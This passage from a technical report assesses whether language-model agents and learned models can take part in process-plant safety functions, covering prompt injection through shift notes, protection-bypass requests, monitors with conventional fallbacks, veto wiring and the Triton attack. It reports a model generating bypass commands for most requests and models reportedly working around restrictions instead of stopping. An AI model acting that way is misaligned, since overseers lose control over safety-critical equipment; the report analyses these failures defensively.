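There is less evidence on how consistently larger models decide. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination of model, check and scenario only once. Alhazmi ran each scenario three times, but with different measurement noise each time, and did not repeat calls on identical inputs. His results therefore do not show how often Sonnet-5 would decide differently when given the same input.

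A designer might ask the agent five times and take the majority answer. If each call had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about 0.9% of the time, still above the vessel's 0.5% limit. In practice, the five answers would share many errors, as identical copies of a classifier do, and the extra calls take time or computing power.

Developers can remove much of the randomness by fixing the model's sampling settings. The same input should then give nearly the same output each time, but a plant hardly ever produces the same input twice. A better test is to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two simultaneous alarms or a pressure of 46.1 bar instead of 46.2, and count how often the decision changes.

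### Instructions hidden in plant text

An agent that reads shift notes, maintenance records or alarm descriptions may treat text in them as an instruction. When an attacker causes this deliberately, it is called prompt injection. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) considers prompt injection a credible threat as soon as an agent reads plant text. CISA and ASD's ACSC list it among the risks specific to AI.

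Text can mislead an agent without being malicious. Suppose a technician writes "pressure transmitter reads high, ignore until replaced" in the log and replaces the transmitter the next day without deleting the note. A week later the outlet blocks. An agent with a veto could find the old note and hold the inlet open because of it. The note would not affect the 47-bar limit, which depends only on the measured pressure.

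Published tests of process-plant agents against hidden instructions are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from Taukoor and colleagues, who tested ten open requests that claimed approval without proof. Mistral 7B refused none of them when given only the text, and one when also given the rules. In a separate test, the same model had to translate requests into controller commands, and it produced a command for 83 of 87 requests to bypass a protection. Telling it to refuse unsafe requests reduced this to 66, still most of them.

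Stronger models may well resist better, but they can also be more resourceful at working around restrictions. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes done this during tests and internal use instead of stopping.

The rule-based check in *OperAItor* is more promising. It accepts evidence only from a record of measurements, alarms and equipment states that the software compiles itself, and treats the model's own statements as unproven. A note in the log could still mislead the agent, but the agent couldn't cite its own reading of the note as proof that a transmitter was faulty. In an offline test with 20 deliberately improper proposals, the check blocked 12, including four attempts to bypass a safety function. It is a useful filter, but it should not be the only protection between the agent and a shutdown valve.

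### Freezing the version

A plant can keep a copy of an open model and record a digital fingerprint of the file, as the Singapore researchers did. A plant that uses a cloud model depends on the provider, and Vyas and colleagues warn that such models may change without notice even when they have version numbers. They recommend logging the exact version with every decision and replaying recorded faults after each update.

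The frozen version of the agent has to include the prompt, the settings, the tools and the documents it can search, as well as the model file. In Alhazmi's study, Sonnet-5 ignored a requested change of product grade in all three runs of one scenario. After he added a line to the plant summary showing the gap between the requested and actual grade, it corrected the grade in all three. In another scenario, the same model kept the plant running when its reasoning setting was high and tripped it when the setting was low. An apparently minor edit to the summary, or a lower reasoning setting, can therefore change the safety function as much as a new model would.

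Saved transcripts don't solve this problem. Alhazmi stored every response so that others can replay his experiments exactly, which is good practice for research, but a replay only reproduces the model's outputs from July 2026. Plant operators need to know what the model will output at the next demand, and they can't find out if the provider has withdrawn the version he tested.

### The December 2025 guidance

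CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their guidance with seven partner agencies, including the American NSA and the British, Canadian and German cyber-security authorities. They advise almost unconditionally against letting language models make safety decisions. They place language models mainly in business networks, where the models work on data exported from the plant, and they place predictive machine-learning models closer to the equipment. For any AI that actively controls equipment, they want a person in the loop, a way to return to conventional or manual control, and logs that separate the AI's actions from those of people and other machines. They also suggest first checking whether an established technology would do the job.

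The guidance is voluntary and predates the 2026 plant simulations. Alhazmi argues that his results contradict the view that language models are too random to rely on in or above a safety-critical loop. The results are good evidence against the broadest form of that view, since a general-purpose model managed a difficult plant. But his agent worked below an independent safety system that he left in place, and he claims no safety integrity level for the agent, so his results don't conflict with the agencies' advice on safety decisions.

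Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, reach a conclusion similar to the agencies' and place highly autonomous agents in the class for which ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers no adequate methods. They argue from the literature and measure no failure rates. They propose detecting unfamiliar inputs, showing the operator what the agent is doing internally, and letting the operator decide whether to intervene. This could work for a slow fault, but on the vessel, an agent that takes 28 of the operator's 90 seconds leaves about a minute to judge both the plant and the agent.

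### Diagnosis and drafting trip logic

The best argument for an agent is that it might recognise an event no rule covers. If a hydrate plug blocked the transmitter's sensing line as well as the outlet, the trip would never act. An agent could detect that more gas is entering than leaving, find a note about wet gas in the shift log, and warn the operator that the pressure reading must be wrong.

Tests only partly support this hope. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), the older model GPT-4o scored 100% on cases covered by a written procedure but only 41% on unexpected events, where such an agent would be most useful. Sonnet-5 did much better at diagnosis, but it chose from a list of twelve possible answers, and every dangerous scenario had a ready-made remedy. Conventional software is also a serious alternative. In *OperAItor*,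 a simple diagnostic program ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios, compared with 15 for GPT-5 nano and 18 for the larger GPT-5 mini.

For diagnosis, the agent needs only a screen and read access to plant data. It should be free to warn that conditions are worse than they look, but not to dismiss a high reading as false, because that could act as a veto. To start a standby pump or reduce the feed as well, it needs permission to send a short list of commands to the BPCS. These commands can prevent demands on the safety system, but, as with the leaking drum, they can also make one happen sooner, so the plant would have to include the agent's mistakes among the causes in its hazard study. None of these uses requires a connection to the safety controller.

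Agents may be more valuable before the plant starts up. Engineers usually set out trip logic in a cause-and-effect matrix, a table that matches each trip condition to the valves and machines it must act on. A language model could draft the matrix from the hazard study and plant drawings, then turn it into function blocks. Taukoor and colleagues cite two projects, LLM4PLC and Spec2Control, that use language models to write control programs.

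Most of the earlier objections are much weaker here. The model can take an hour, and its drafts can differ between attempts, because engineers verify and freeze the one they choose. The finished logic is ordinary code that they can review and test under the existing standards. The model needs access to documents but not to the running plant, and an engineer loads the program.

The remaining danger is that a draft looks plausible but omits something. If the model leaves out the row that closes the inlet at 47 bar, a reviewer who checks only the rows in the draft won't notice. Reviewers should therefore work from the hazard study to the matrix, and write the tests without looking at the draft. A plant could also use software to compare its matrix with its controller program, as *OperAItor* automatically does with its documented interlocks and the running logic.

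Asking a model to check its own draft is a poor substitute for independent review. When Vyas and Mercangöz had each model review its own proposed actions, plant stops rose from 13 to 15 with Llama 3.2 3B. With GPT-5 nano, they rose from 9 to 11 in one set of runs and fell from 7 to 6 in another. These were operating decisions rather than trip logic, but a model that has misread a drawing may easily misread it again when it reviews its work.

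## Combining the model with a conventional trip and a fallback

A learned model that is too unreliable to control the vessel's trip alone may still be useful alongside equipment that is reliable enough. Clause 10 of TR 5469 takes this approach and favours designs that tolerate the model's failures over those that rely only on a better model. It describes three architectures, which can be used separately or together: a monitor that can switch from the model to a conventional backup, a supervisor that restricts the model to safe outputs, and several models that vote. Myklebust and colleagues show all three in a single safety function, although they expect safety functions to include AI only rarely.

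### Switching to a conventional backup

Suppose a model decides when to close the vessel's inlet, with the 47-bar comparison as its backup. In each cycle the model reads its inputs and returns "demand" or "no demand". A monitor checks the inputs, the output and perhaps the model's internal state. If everything looks normal, the model's answer goes to the valve. Otherwise the monitor disconnects the model and the fixed comparison controls the valve. TR 5469 also accepts a simple fail-safe action as the backup, such as cutting the power, which on this vessel closes the inlet.

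The monitor's task is difficult because separate limits on each input would miss unfamiliar combinations. For example, a pressure of 42 bar, a full inlet flow and an open outlet valve may each be within the normal range, even though the three never occur together in the training data. The model's own confidence is also an unreliable guide, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

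A statistical detector of unfamiliar data can help trigger the fallback. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) tested one on autonomous vehicles driving in a platoon. The detector moved the vehicles to a cautious fallback even when their speed and spacing looked normal, but it occasionally missed unreliable predictions.

Control engineers call this kind of design a Simplex architecture. An unverified, high-performance controller runs the plant, a verified baseline controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as "recoverable" if the baseline controller can take over and keep the plant within its limits from then on. A plant can be unrecoverable while still within its limits, because it takes time to respond.

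On the vessel, let p be the pressure in bar, r its rate of rise in bar a minute, and T the time in minutes until the inlet is fully shut. The relief valve stays closed only if

p + rT < 50

If the pressure rises by 2 bar a minute and the valve takes 30 seconds to close, the monitor has to switch to the backup before the pressure reaches 49 bar. If the monitor checks only once a minute, it may switch up to a minute late, so T grows to 1.5 minutes and the threshold falls to 47 bar. If some blockages raise the pressure by 6 bar a minute, even a continuous monitor has to switch by 47 bar. If it waited until 49 bar, the pressure would reach 52 bar even if the backup worked perfectly.

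Process plants already have something like a Simplex architecture, in which the BPCS is the unverified controller and the SIS is both the switch and the backup. A learned controller in the BPCS fits this arrangement without any change to the trip. A learned trip fits less well because it replaces the backup, so the designer has to provide another.

The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if an operating-system fault crashes the safety controller or the decision module, the plant loses its protection. The model should therefore run on a different computer from the monitor and the backup, both of which could run on the vessel's existing safety controller.

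Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) present a later version of Simplex in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. It replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation, so even the backup can be a neural network. They prove that the architecture is safe, and in their tests it prevented collisions between simulated F-16s even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. This version is useful when no simple backup exists, but a backup that closes an inlet valve is simple enough to verify in advance.

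*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that can return control to the neural network after the backup takes over, whereas the traditional design leaves the backup in control permanently. The new design can also retrain the network during operation. A plant should be wary of both features, since a trip should not normally reset itself and TR 5469 rules out learning in service for such a model.

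### Confining the model to safe outputs

A supervisor can leave the model in control but limit its output. For each set of inputs, a conventional program calculates a permitted range and clips the model's output to that range. Some engineers call this a safety cage.

A fixed range works poorly on equipment that responds over time. Suppose the model sets how far a throttling valve on the inlet opens, and the supervisor caps the opening at 80%. If the outlet blocks, the pressure keeps rising at any opening, so the cap only delays overpressure. For such equipment, TR 5469 recommends control barrier functions, which limit how fast the plant may approach the edge of the safe region.

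With 47 bar as the edge, the supervisor would enforce

dp/dt ≤ α(47 − p)

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. If α is 0.5 per minute, the pressure may rise by 3.5 bar a minute at 40 bar, by 1 bar a minute at 45, and not at all at 47. When a blocked outlet raises the pressure by 2 bar a minute, the supervisor starts to throttle the inlet at 43 bar. If the valve responds quickly enough, the pressure levels off below 47 and the trip never has to act.

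The vessel's shutdown valve can't throttle, so the same rule could only determine when it shuts. The rule would shut it at 43 bar, two minutes earlier than the conventional trip and before the operator's alarm at 44 bar. It would also shut the inlet during a brief pressure swing that the BPCS could have corrected. A larger α would reduce these false trips but leave less time.

A supervisor has to check sequences of actions as well as single ones. In Alhazmi's simulation, a series of individually approved corrections drained a vessel. The rule-based check in *OperAItor* let through eight of 20 improper proposals, so a plant that uses such a check should keep its conventional safety functions in service.

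The agents in both studies operated the plant and did not decide on trips. No one appears to have published a test, on a real or simulated process plant, of a learned trip with a monitor and a conventional fallback. Researchers have tested Simplex designs on robots, simulated aircraft, a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. The pancreas is probably the closest to a process plant, because its controller doses a substance to keep a measured quantity within limits.

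A common objection is that a supervisor tight enough to be safe makes the model useless. TR 5469 acknowledges that simple limits can make the model merely imitate the limiter. Suppose the model on the vessel may withhold the trip between 47 and 48.5 bar, and fixed logic shuts the inlet above that. A wrong veto then delays the trip by 45 seconds, and the pressure peaks at 49.5 bar, just below the relief valve's setting. The veto does almost no harm, but it also prevents very few false trips, because a transmitter that fails high will usually read far above 48.5 bar and trip the vessel anyway. A wider band would let the model block more false trips, but the relief valve would open whenever the model vetoed a real one.

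The objection is weaker for a model that acts well before the limit. A learned controller that reduces the feed at 42 bar could prevent a demand without the supervisor intervening. The objection is also weaker for hazards with no simple limit, such as a gas leak visible only on camera, but for those hazards the designer has no rule to give the supervisor. Confining the output therefore suits learned controllers much better than learned trips.

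### Voting among different models

Identical models tend to fail together, so TR 5469 recommends making redundant models differ. Separate teams can develop them with different training data, labelling rules, sensors, hardware or types of AI. On the vessel, one model might rely mainly on the pressure and another on the flows.

Suppose that three models replace the 47-bar comparison, that each misses 1% of demands, and that the valve closes when two of them signal a demand. If their misses are independent, the group misses 3 × 0.01², or 0.0003 of demands. If a share s of each model's misses is common to all three, the group misses about

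0.01s + 3 × [0.01(1 − s)]²

| Share of misses in common | Missed by the group | Loop with one valve | Loop with two valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 | 0.0052 | 0.0019 |
| 10% | 0.0012 | 0.0062 | 0.0028 |
| 50% | 0.0051 | 0.0100 | 0.0067 |
| All | 0.0100 | 0.0149 | 0.0116 |

With one valve, even fully independent models would not meet the target of 0.005, while with two valves, meeting it depends on s. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) uses 10% as a conservative common-cause factor for redundant safety hardware, but nobody has a similar basis for choosing a figure for learned models.

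TR 5469 suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common failures. This takes many runs. Of the 598 simulated blockages needed to support the original target, each model would miss about six, too few to measure how often the models miss the same ones. Ten thousand runs would give about 100 misses for each model, but errors in the simulator could still affect all the models.

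### Either may trip, or both must agree

A conventional trip differs more from a learned model than a second learned model would. Suppose one model misses 1% of demands, and its misses are independent of the transmitter's failures. The model has its own sensors but shares the safety controller and the shutdown valve with the conventional trip.

If either the transmitter or the model may trip the vessel, detection fails only when both fail:

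0.00131 × 0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.00350 = 0.0036

If both must agree, either failure is enough to block the trip:

0.00131 + 0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.00350 = 0.0149

Adding the model cuts the loop's probability of failing on demand by only about a quarter, from 0.0049 to 0.0036, because the loop still fails when the valve sticks. A model that never missed a demand would also give 0.0036. A second ordinary transmitter would give 0.0037, and a second shutdown valve without a model would give 0.0016.

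The veto leaves the loop at SIL 1, no better than with the model as sole decider. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) explains, in a study of an emergency braking system, that the failure of any element in a single channel defeats the whole channel. A veto adds the model to the trip channel, so a failure of the model defeats that channel too.

These results depend on the independence assumption. In the next table, the model's 1% is its total miss rate, including any misses caused by shared sensors.

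| How far the model depends on the safety transmitter | Either may trip | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.0036 | 0.0149 |
| 10% of the transmitter's dangerous failures also defeat the model | 0.0037 | 0.0148 |
| All of the transmitter's dangerous failures also defeat the model | 0.0049 | 0.0136 |

In the last row, the added model adds no protection, because if the transmitter sticks at 41 bar, the model receives the same wrong reading as the conventional trip. Sharing the transmitter makes the veto slightly less harmful, but only because some failures that would have blocked the trip separately now happen together.

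An added model is more valuable when the transmitter has a weakness that the basic calculation leaves out. Suppose again that in 1% of blockages, a hydrate plug also blocks the transmitter's sensing line. The chance that the pressure measurement fails on a demand rises to 0.0113, and the conventional loop to 0.0149. A model that recognises nine in ten of those cases from the flows brings it back to

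0.0113 × 0.1 + 0.0001 + 0.00350 = 0.0047

which is just within the target. But a conventional rule that compares inflow with outflow might do the same, and it would be easier to verify.

### False trips and the case against a veto

The two arrangements have the opposite effect on false trips. The transmitter reads falsely high 0.0088 times a year. A model that wrongly signals a demand once in a million decisions does so 0.53 times a year. If either can trip the plant on its own, the total is 0.54 false trips a year, about sixty times the conventional rate.

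If the model and the conventional trip must both agree before the plant shuts down, a false high reading causes a trip only when the model is wrong at the same time. A technician takes 24 hours to repair the transmitter. The model makes 1,440 decisions in that time, and the chance that at least one is wrong is about 0.0014. That gives roughly one false trip in 80,000 years. But if the model reads the same transmitter, the false reading may cause the model to err too.

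| Arrangement | PFDavg of the loop | False trips a year from sensing and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional trip alone | 0.0049 | 0.0088 |
| Either may trip | 0.0036 | 0.54 |
| Both must agree, separate sensors | 0.0149 | 0.00001 |
| Both must agree, shared transmitter that misleads the model half the time | 0.0136 | 0.0044 |
| Three ordinary transmitters, 2oo3 | 0.0037 | 0.00044 |

The three ordinary transmitters reduce both kinds of error without a learned model. An assessor should ask why the plant can't use them before considering a veto.

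On this vessel, the veto also costs more than it saves. It can prevent at most 0.0088 false trips a year, worth about $8,800. But it raises the chance of missing a demand by 0.01. With 0.01 demands a year and a $500 million loss for each one missed, that adds an expected $50,000 a year in losses. The veto would break even if the conventional trip acted falsely once every 20 years, but the loop would still miss its reliability target.

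A model that can only add trips is much easier to defend. The conventional trip protects the vessel whatever the model does, so the assessor need not accept any claim about the model's miss rate. The model's false trip rate matters instead, and engineers can measure it in ordinary operation, without waiting for blockages, by recording the model's decisions before connecting it to the valve.

Justifying added trips may still take a lot of data. Because the vessel already has an alarm and a working trip, an extra model is worth adding only if it makes no more than one false trip in 21 million decisions. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes about 120 vessel-years without a false trip, or a little over a year on 100 similar vessels. The case for added trips also doesn't apply to a reactor that must not stop halfway.

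Ding and colleagues similarly keep their humanoid robot's laser-based obstacle stop outside the certified safety argument because they have not established its reliability or independence. The stop supplements the certified light curtain, whose rating does not depend on it.

### Default behaviour when the model has no usable answer

A model sometimes loses an input, receives unfamiliar data, or produces a late or low-confidence output. The specification must state in advance what happens in each case. In their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the monitor into an environment guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. On the vessel, the environment guard could check for unfamiliar gas or operating modes, the health guard for missing inputs and late outputs, and the behaviour guard for outputs that contradict the physics.

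The plant can respond by tripping, handing the decision to fixed logic, or only sounding an alarm. The frequencies in this table are illustrative.

| Condition | Occurrences a year | Duration of each | Hours a year | Added trips a year if the default is to trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost input | 2 | 4 hours | 8 | 2 |
| Late answer | 12 | 1 minute | 0.2 | 12 |
| Low confidence | 6 | 10 minutes | 1 | 6 |
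| Unfamiliar data | 4 | 24 hours | 96 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | | 105 | 24 |

Tripping the vessel every time the monitor flags unfamiliar data would cause 24 shutdowns a year, at a cost of about $24 million. A restart could also trigger another trip, because it produces conditions that are rare in the training data and the monitor may flag them.

Switching to the 47-bar comparison adds no trips other than the comparison's own false trips. If the model can only add trips, the vessel loses only the model's extra protection for 105 hours a year (1.2%), and PFDavg stays at about 0.0036.

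An alarm alone also adds no trips, but its effect on safety depends on the model's authority. If the conventional trip is in service, the alarm only alerts the crew that the extra protection is missing. If the model alone decides when to trip, the vessel has no automatic protection during those 105 hours. If the operator then does not act in time, PFDavg rises from 0.0149 to about 0.027, more than five times the target. The true figure could be higher, because unfamiliar data and blockages may both be more common during start-up.

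For this vessel, the best default in all four cases is to hand over to the fixed logic and sound an alarm. A single late answer may not justify this, so a designer could allow one missed cycle before handing over if the total delay still fits within the 30-second response time. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly advise plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety procedures.

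Another option for a lost input is a simpler model that doesn't use it. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) argues that this is more predictable than training the main model to cope with missing data. If the inlet flow meter failed, a second model could continue with the other three inputs. But the plant would need separate evidence for the second model, and the vessel already has the pressure limit as a fallback.

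The choice is harder when there is no fixed logic to fall back on. A camera-based leak detector with a dirty lens can only trip the plant or call for a person. Tripping is reasonable if stopping is safe and the fault is rare. Otherwise, the plant could send someone with a portable gas detector and trip unless someone confirms within a set time that the area is clear.

Cutting the power is dangerous on some equipment. Ding and colleagues' humanoid robot would fall over without power, so when it loses communication, a watchdog timer commands it to stand still and keep its balance. This default depends on the robot's own control software, which has no safety rating. Cutting the power is also dangerous for a reactor that needs cooling or an inhibitor, so its default action must have its own power supply and must not rely on the model that has just failed.

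None of these defaults helps when the monitor detects nothing unusual. If the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence on ordinary-looking data, that answer goes directly to the valve, so the model's measured miss rate must include such errors.

### Separation from the safety network and the Triton attack

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a plant in Saudi Arabia. *How may cybersecurity impact the design of safety instrumented systems?* (Lundteigen, 2024) describes this as the first publicly known attack on a safety instrumented system (SIS). According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved from the office network through the control network into the safety system. There they installed malware, now called Triton, that altered the controllers' firmware in memory.

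The attackers intended the safety system to stop protecting the plant while appearing to work normally, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. Instead, the malware caused faults that led the controllers to start two automatic emergency shutdowns. The investigation that followed uncovered the attack.

Two ordinary weaknesses made the attack easier. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the safety system was connected to the operations network, against best practice. The controller's physical key switch was also in "program" mode. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, notes that "run" mode would have prevented arbitrary changes to the logic. The controller had three processors that voted on every output, but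 all three ran the same logic. Voting protects against a random fault in one processor, but not against a malicious change loaded into all three.

A learned model will often need a link between the safety system and the control network, and Dragos compares several arrangements. On a shared network, an intruder in the control system can reach the safety controller's programming service. A read-only firewall blocks that route unless the firewall has a weakness. A data diode, which physically carries data in only one direction, is more secure. A completely separate safety network is also more secure, but it can make the safety sensors' readings unavailable for other uses, possibly including the model.

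A data diode is probably the best compromise for the vessel. It lets the safety transmitter's reading reach the model and prevents anything from coming back by the same route. The FBI recommends a one-way gateway for any application that needs data from a safety system. If developers also want the data on the business network for training, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise one-way transfer through an audited intermediate store.

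A model can send a trip signal to the valve without a network connection. The designer can wire a relay contact, operated by the model, in series with the safety controller's output to the solenoid. Opening either contact cuts the current and closes the inlet valve. The model can't supply current of its own, so it can't hold the valve open. If the contacts were in parallel, both would have to open before the valve closed, so the model could block a trip. An assessor can confirm from the wiring diagram that the contacts are in series, without knowing anything about the model.

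The wiring also determines what happens when the model's computer crashes. If the relay needs power to stay closed, a crash trips the vessel. A watchdog can instead raise an alarm and hand over to the conventional trip by closing a second contact that bridges the model's contact. Operators should have a key switch that does the same. Neither the watchdog nor the switch may bridge the safety controller's own contact.

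An intruder who took over this model could shut the plant down repeatedly but could not stop the 47-bar trip from working. If the model could veto the trip, the intruder could block it during a real overpressure. Repeated shutdowns would still be serious, and Dragos considers a forced shutdown the easier and more likely result of an attack on a safety system, because causing physical damage requires detailed knowledge of the process.

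Authority to change trip limits or bypasses is the hardest kind to reconcile with separation. The model would need write access to the safety controller, the kind of access the Triton attackers worked to get. The FBI advises plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks, control the position of the controller's key switch, and show an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. If a model routinely put the controller in that mode to change limits, the crew would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

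If a plant has a good reason to vary the limit, engineers can program two fixed values into the safety controller, such as 45 and 47 bar, and test both. The model could then select the lower value through a single wired input, with 47 bar as the default when the signal is absent. This would let the model make the trip act earlier than the default, but never later, without write access to the controller.

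## Overseeing and changing the model in service

Series wiring can stop a model from holding the vessel's inlet open, but people still have to decide when to restart the plant and whether to accept a retrained version of the model. They make these decisions for as long as the plant runs, often at night and under pressure to keep producing. An assessor who approves a model is therefore also approving the procedures for making these decisions.

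### Manual shutdown, bypass and reset

Clause 11.2.8 of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2016) requires a manual means of operating the final elements, such as an emergency stop button, that is "independent of the logic solver". If a learned model is part of the logic solver, the button's command can't pass through the model. On the vessel, the button can open its own contact in the solenoid circuit, which closes the inlet whatever the controller and the model are doing.

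People need this authority because they may know things that no instrument measures. An operator who smells gas at the flange must be able to close the inlet even if every reading looks normal. The button operates the same shutdown valve as the trip, so it can't help when that valve sticks. The clause allows an exception where the safety requirements specification directs otherwise, so an assessor should check that nobody has used it to route the button through the model.

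Bypasses have stricter rules. Under clause 16.2.4, a plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Operators must know how long the bypass may last and what to do before removing it. Clause 16.2.7 requires a bypass log and states that "All bypasses need authorization and indication". Key locks or passwords must protect the bypass switches, and a note suggests limiting how many bypasses can be active at once.

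These clauses don't explicitly require a person to give the authorisation. But a model that both requests and grants a bypass removes the independent judgement that authorisation is meant to provide. Suppose a technician bypasses the vessel's transmitter, and the plant compensates by posting an operator with a radio beside a local pressure gauge. Somebody has to confirm that the operator is there and the radio works, which the model probably can't do. The model could still alert the crew when a bypass is about to reach its time limit.

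Operators may also want to bypass the model itself. If the model can only add trips and the plant takes no credit for it, they can switch it off without losing any credited protection, although they should still log the bypass. If the plant does take credit for the model, the bypass clauses apply to it as they do to a transmitter.

Under clause 11.2.7, a process that has tripped must stay in its safe state until a person or the system starts a reset, although the specification can make an exception. The first edition (IEC, 2003) uses nearly the same words. Neither edition specifies who must initiate the reset. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* reproduces the list of what the specification must contain, which gives manual, semi-automatic and automatic resets as options. A plant that wants a person to reset the vessel must therefore write that into its specification.

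The vessel should have a manual reset because somebody needs to confirm that the outlet is clear. The model could have authority to refuse a reset, since a wrong refusal only delays production. Manual reset isn't always safer, though. Kenexis recounts an ice storm in Ohio that froze every manual reset in place, and discusses when automatic reset is the lesser hazard. Automatic reset is more likely to be the lesser hazard on equipment that must restart to stay safe, such as a cooling pump.

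### The credit and time for an alarm response

The vessel's LOPA used a one-in-ten chance that the operator fails to respond to the alarm. A common rule of thumb allows that figure only if the operator has at least ten minutes to respond from the control room, or longer if someone has to go out to the plant.

The operator has ninety seconds between the alarm and the trip. The pressure rises at 2 bar a minute, so an alarm ten minutes before the trip would have to sound at 27 bar, far below the normal pressure of 40 bar. Even if a model detected the blockage the moment it happened, the operator would have only three and a half minutes before the pressure reached the trip point of 47 bar. Human review of each trip decision is therefore not a credible safeguard on this vessel. It would be more credible for a fault that raised the pressure by 0.3 bar a minute, because the existing alarm would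 then give ten minutes' warning.

Relying on an operator to take over from a faulty model also adds requirements. Under clause 11.3.1, if a plant compensates for a detected dangerous fault in its safety system by having an operator respond to an alarm, that alarm counts as part of the safety system. If the plant credits the model and depends on an operator to act when a monitor flags a fault in the model, the clause arguably covers the monitor's alarm. The alarm would then need proof tests, change control and the same standard of design as the rest of the system.

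### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a failure in the water supply to the steam generators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, led to an automatic reactor shutdown. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure of the cooling water and then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested the valve had closed, but the light showed only the command sent to the valve, not its position. As water escaped and the pressure fell, an automatic system began injecting emergency cooling water.

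Within minutes, the operators cut this flow back sharply. Their training had taught them not to let the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, fill completely, and its water level was rising. They took this to mean the system had too much water, but the reactor was losing coolant through the stuck valve. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve to stop the leak, and about half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

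The operators in effect had a veto over a safety function, and they used it during a real demand. They followed their training and believed their instruments, so a learned model with the same training examples and readings might well have made the same mistake. The accident is a strong argument against treating human approval as proof that a veto is safe. People may still need to be able to stop a protective action, because some actions are dangerous when they start without cause. But a plant can make protective actions easy to start and require an independent check, such as a second measurement, before anyone stops one.

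### Over-reliance on automated advice

An operator who gets advice from a model may check the plant less carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using student volunteers and a simulated flight task. When an automated aid that was usually right missed an event, volunteers with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. Many also followed wrong advice from the aid that reliable instruments contradicted.

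Students in a simulator are a poor guide to how often an experienced operator would make these errors, and comparable measurements from refinery control rooms are hard to find. Still, the experiment identifies an effect that a plant should allow for. Suppose a model warns the vessel's operator of 90% of blockages. With a warning, the operator fails to respond 5% of the time instead of 10%. Without one, the operator assumes that all is well and fails 50% of the time. The overall failure probability is

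0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

which is hardly better than the 0.1 without a model. If the operator failed 60% of the time when the model was silent, the advice would make matters worse. A trial of an advisory model should therefore measure how the crew and the model perform together, and include cases in which the model is wrong.

### A hydrogen model that only advises

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* describes in detail a model that its designers deliberately kept out of the safety function. The model is for ships refuelling with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into the closed space around the tank connections, a conventional emergency shutdown acts when the concentration reaches the lower flammability limit, about 4% in air. The model is meant to warn operators earlier, so they can increase ventilation or slow the transfer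 and avoid the shutdown.

For the first ten seconds after any of the 29 hydrogen sensors reads above 0.9%, seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from the sensor readings, and the system averages their estimates. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a range as well as a best estimate, then predicts the concentration at any point in the space over the next few time steps. The operator sees the prediction and a map of its uncertainty.

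The researchers used 22 experiments in an open-ended channel 5.8 metres long and ten computer simulations, six of which reproduced experiments. They had no data from a ship. They held out whole tests for the final evaluation, which avoids the problem of shuffled data.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average error in leak rate | 0.052 grams a second, for leaks of up to 1.27 |
| Average error in concentration, given the true leak rate | 1.8 percentage points |
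| Average error in concentration, given the estimated leak rate | 2.5 percentage points |
| Share of readings inside the 95% range | 99.0% |
| Average width of the 95% range | 12.8 percentage points |

The abstract gives the 1.8-point error, but an operator would get the 2.5-point error, because nobody knows the true leak rate during a real leak. That is large compared with a limit of 4%. A plant would most need to know how often the model would warn of the limit in time and how often it would give false alarms, but the study reports neither.

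The treatment of uncertainty is more convincing. An alternative version of the model gave narrower ranges that often missed the true concentration in large leaks, which could have led an operator to trust it when it was wrong. The researchers chose a more cautious version, whose 50% range contained 88% of the readings and was therefore wider than it should have been. Ranges that are too wide are safer than ranges that are too narrow, but a range 12.8 points wide will often leave an operator unsure whether the concentration will be above or below the limit.

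The networks severely underestimated leaks above one gram a second, which were the most dangerous and appeared in few of the tests. The predicted concentrations were therefore too low as well. The researchers cite this as a reason to keep the model advisory. They also argue that models trained on data can't reach the very low failure rates that safety functions need. The emergency shutdown therefore uses conventional logic and meets its reliability target without the model, which receives only a copy of the sensor readings.

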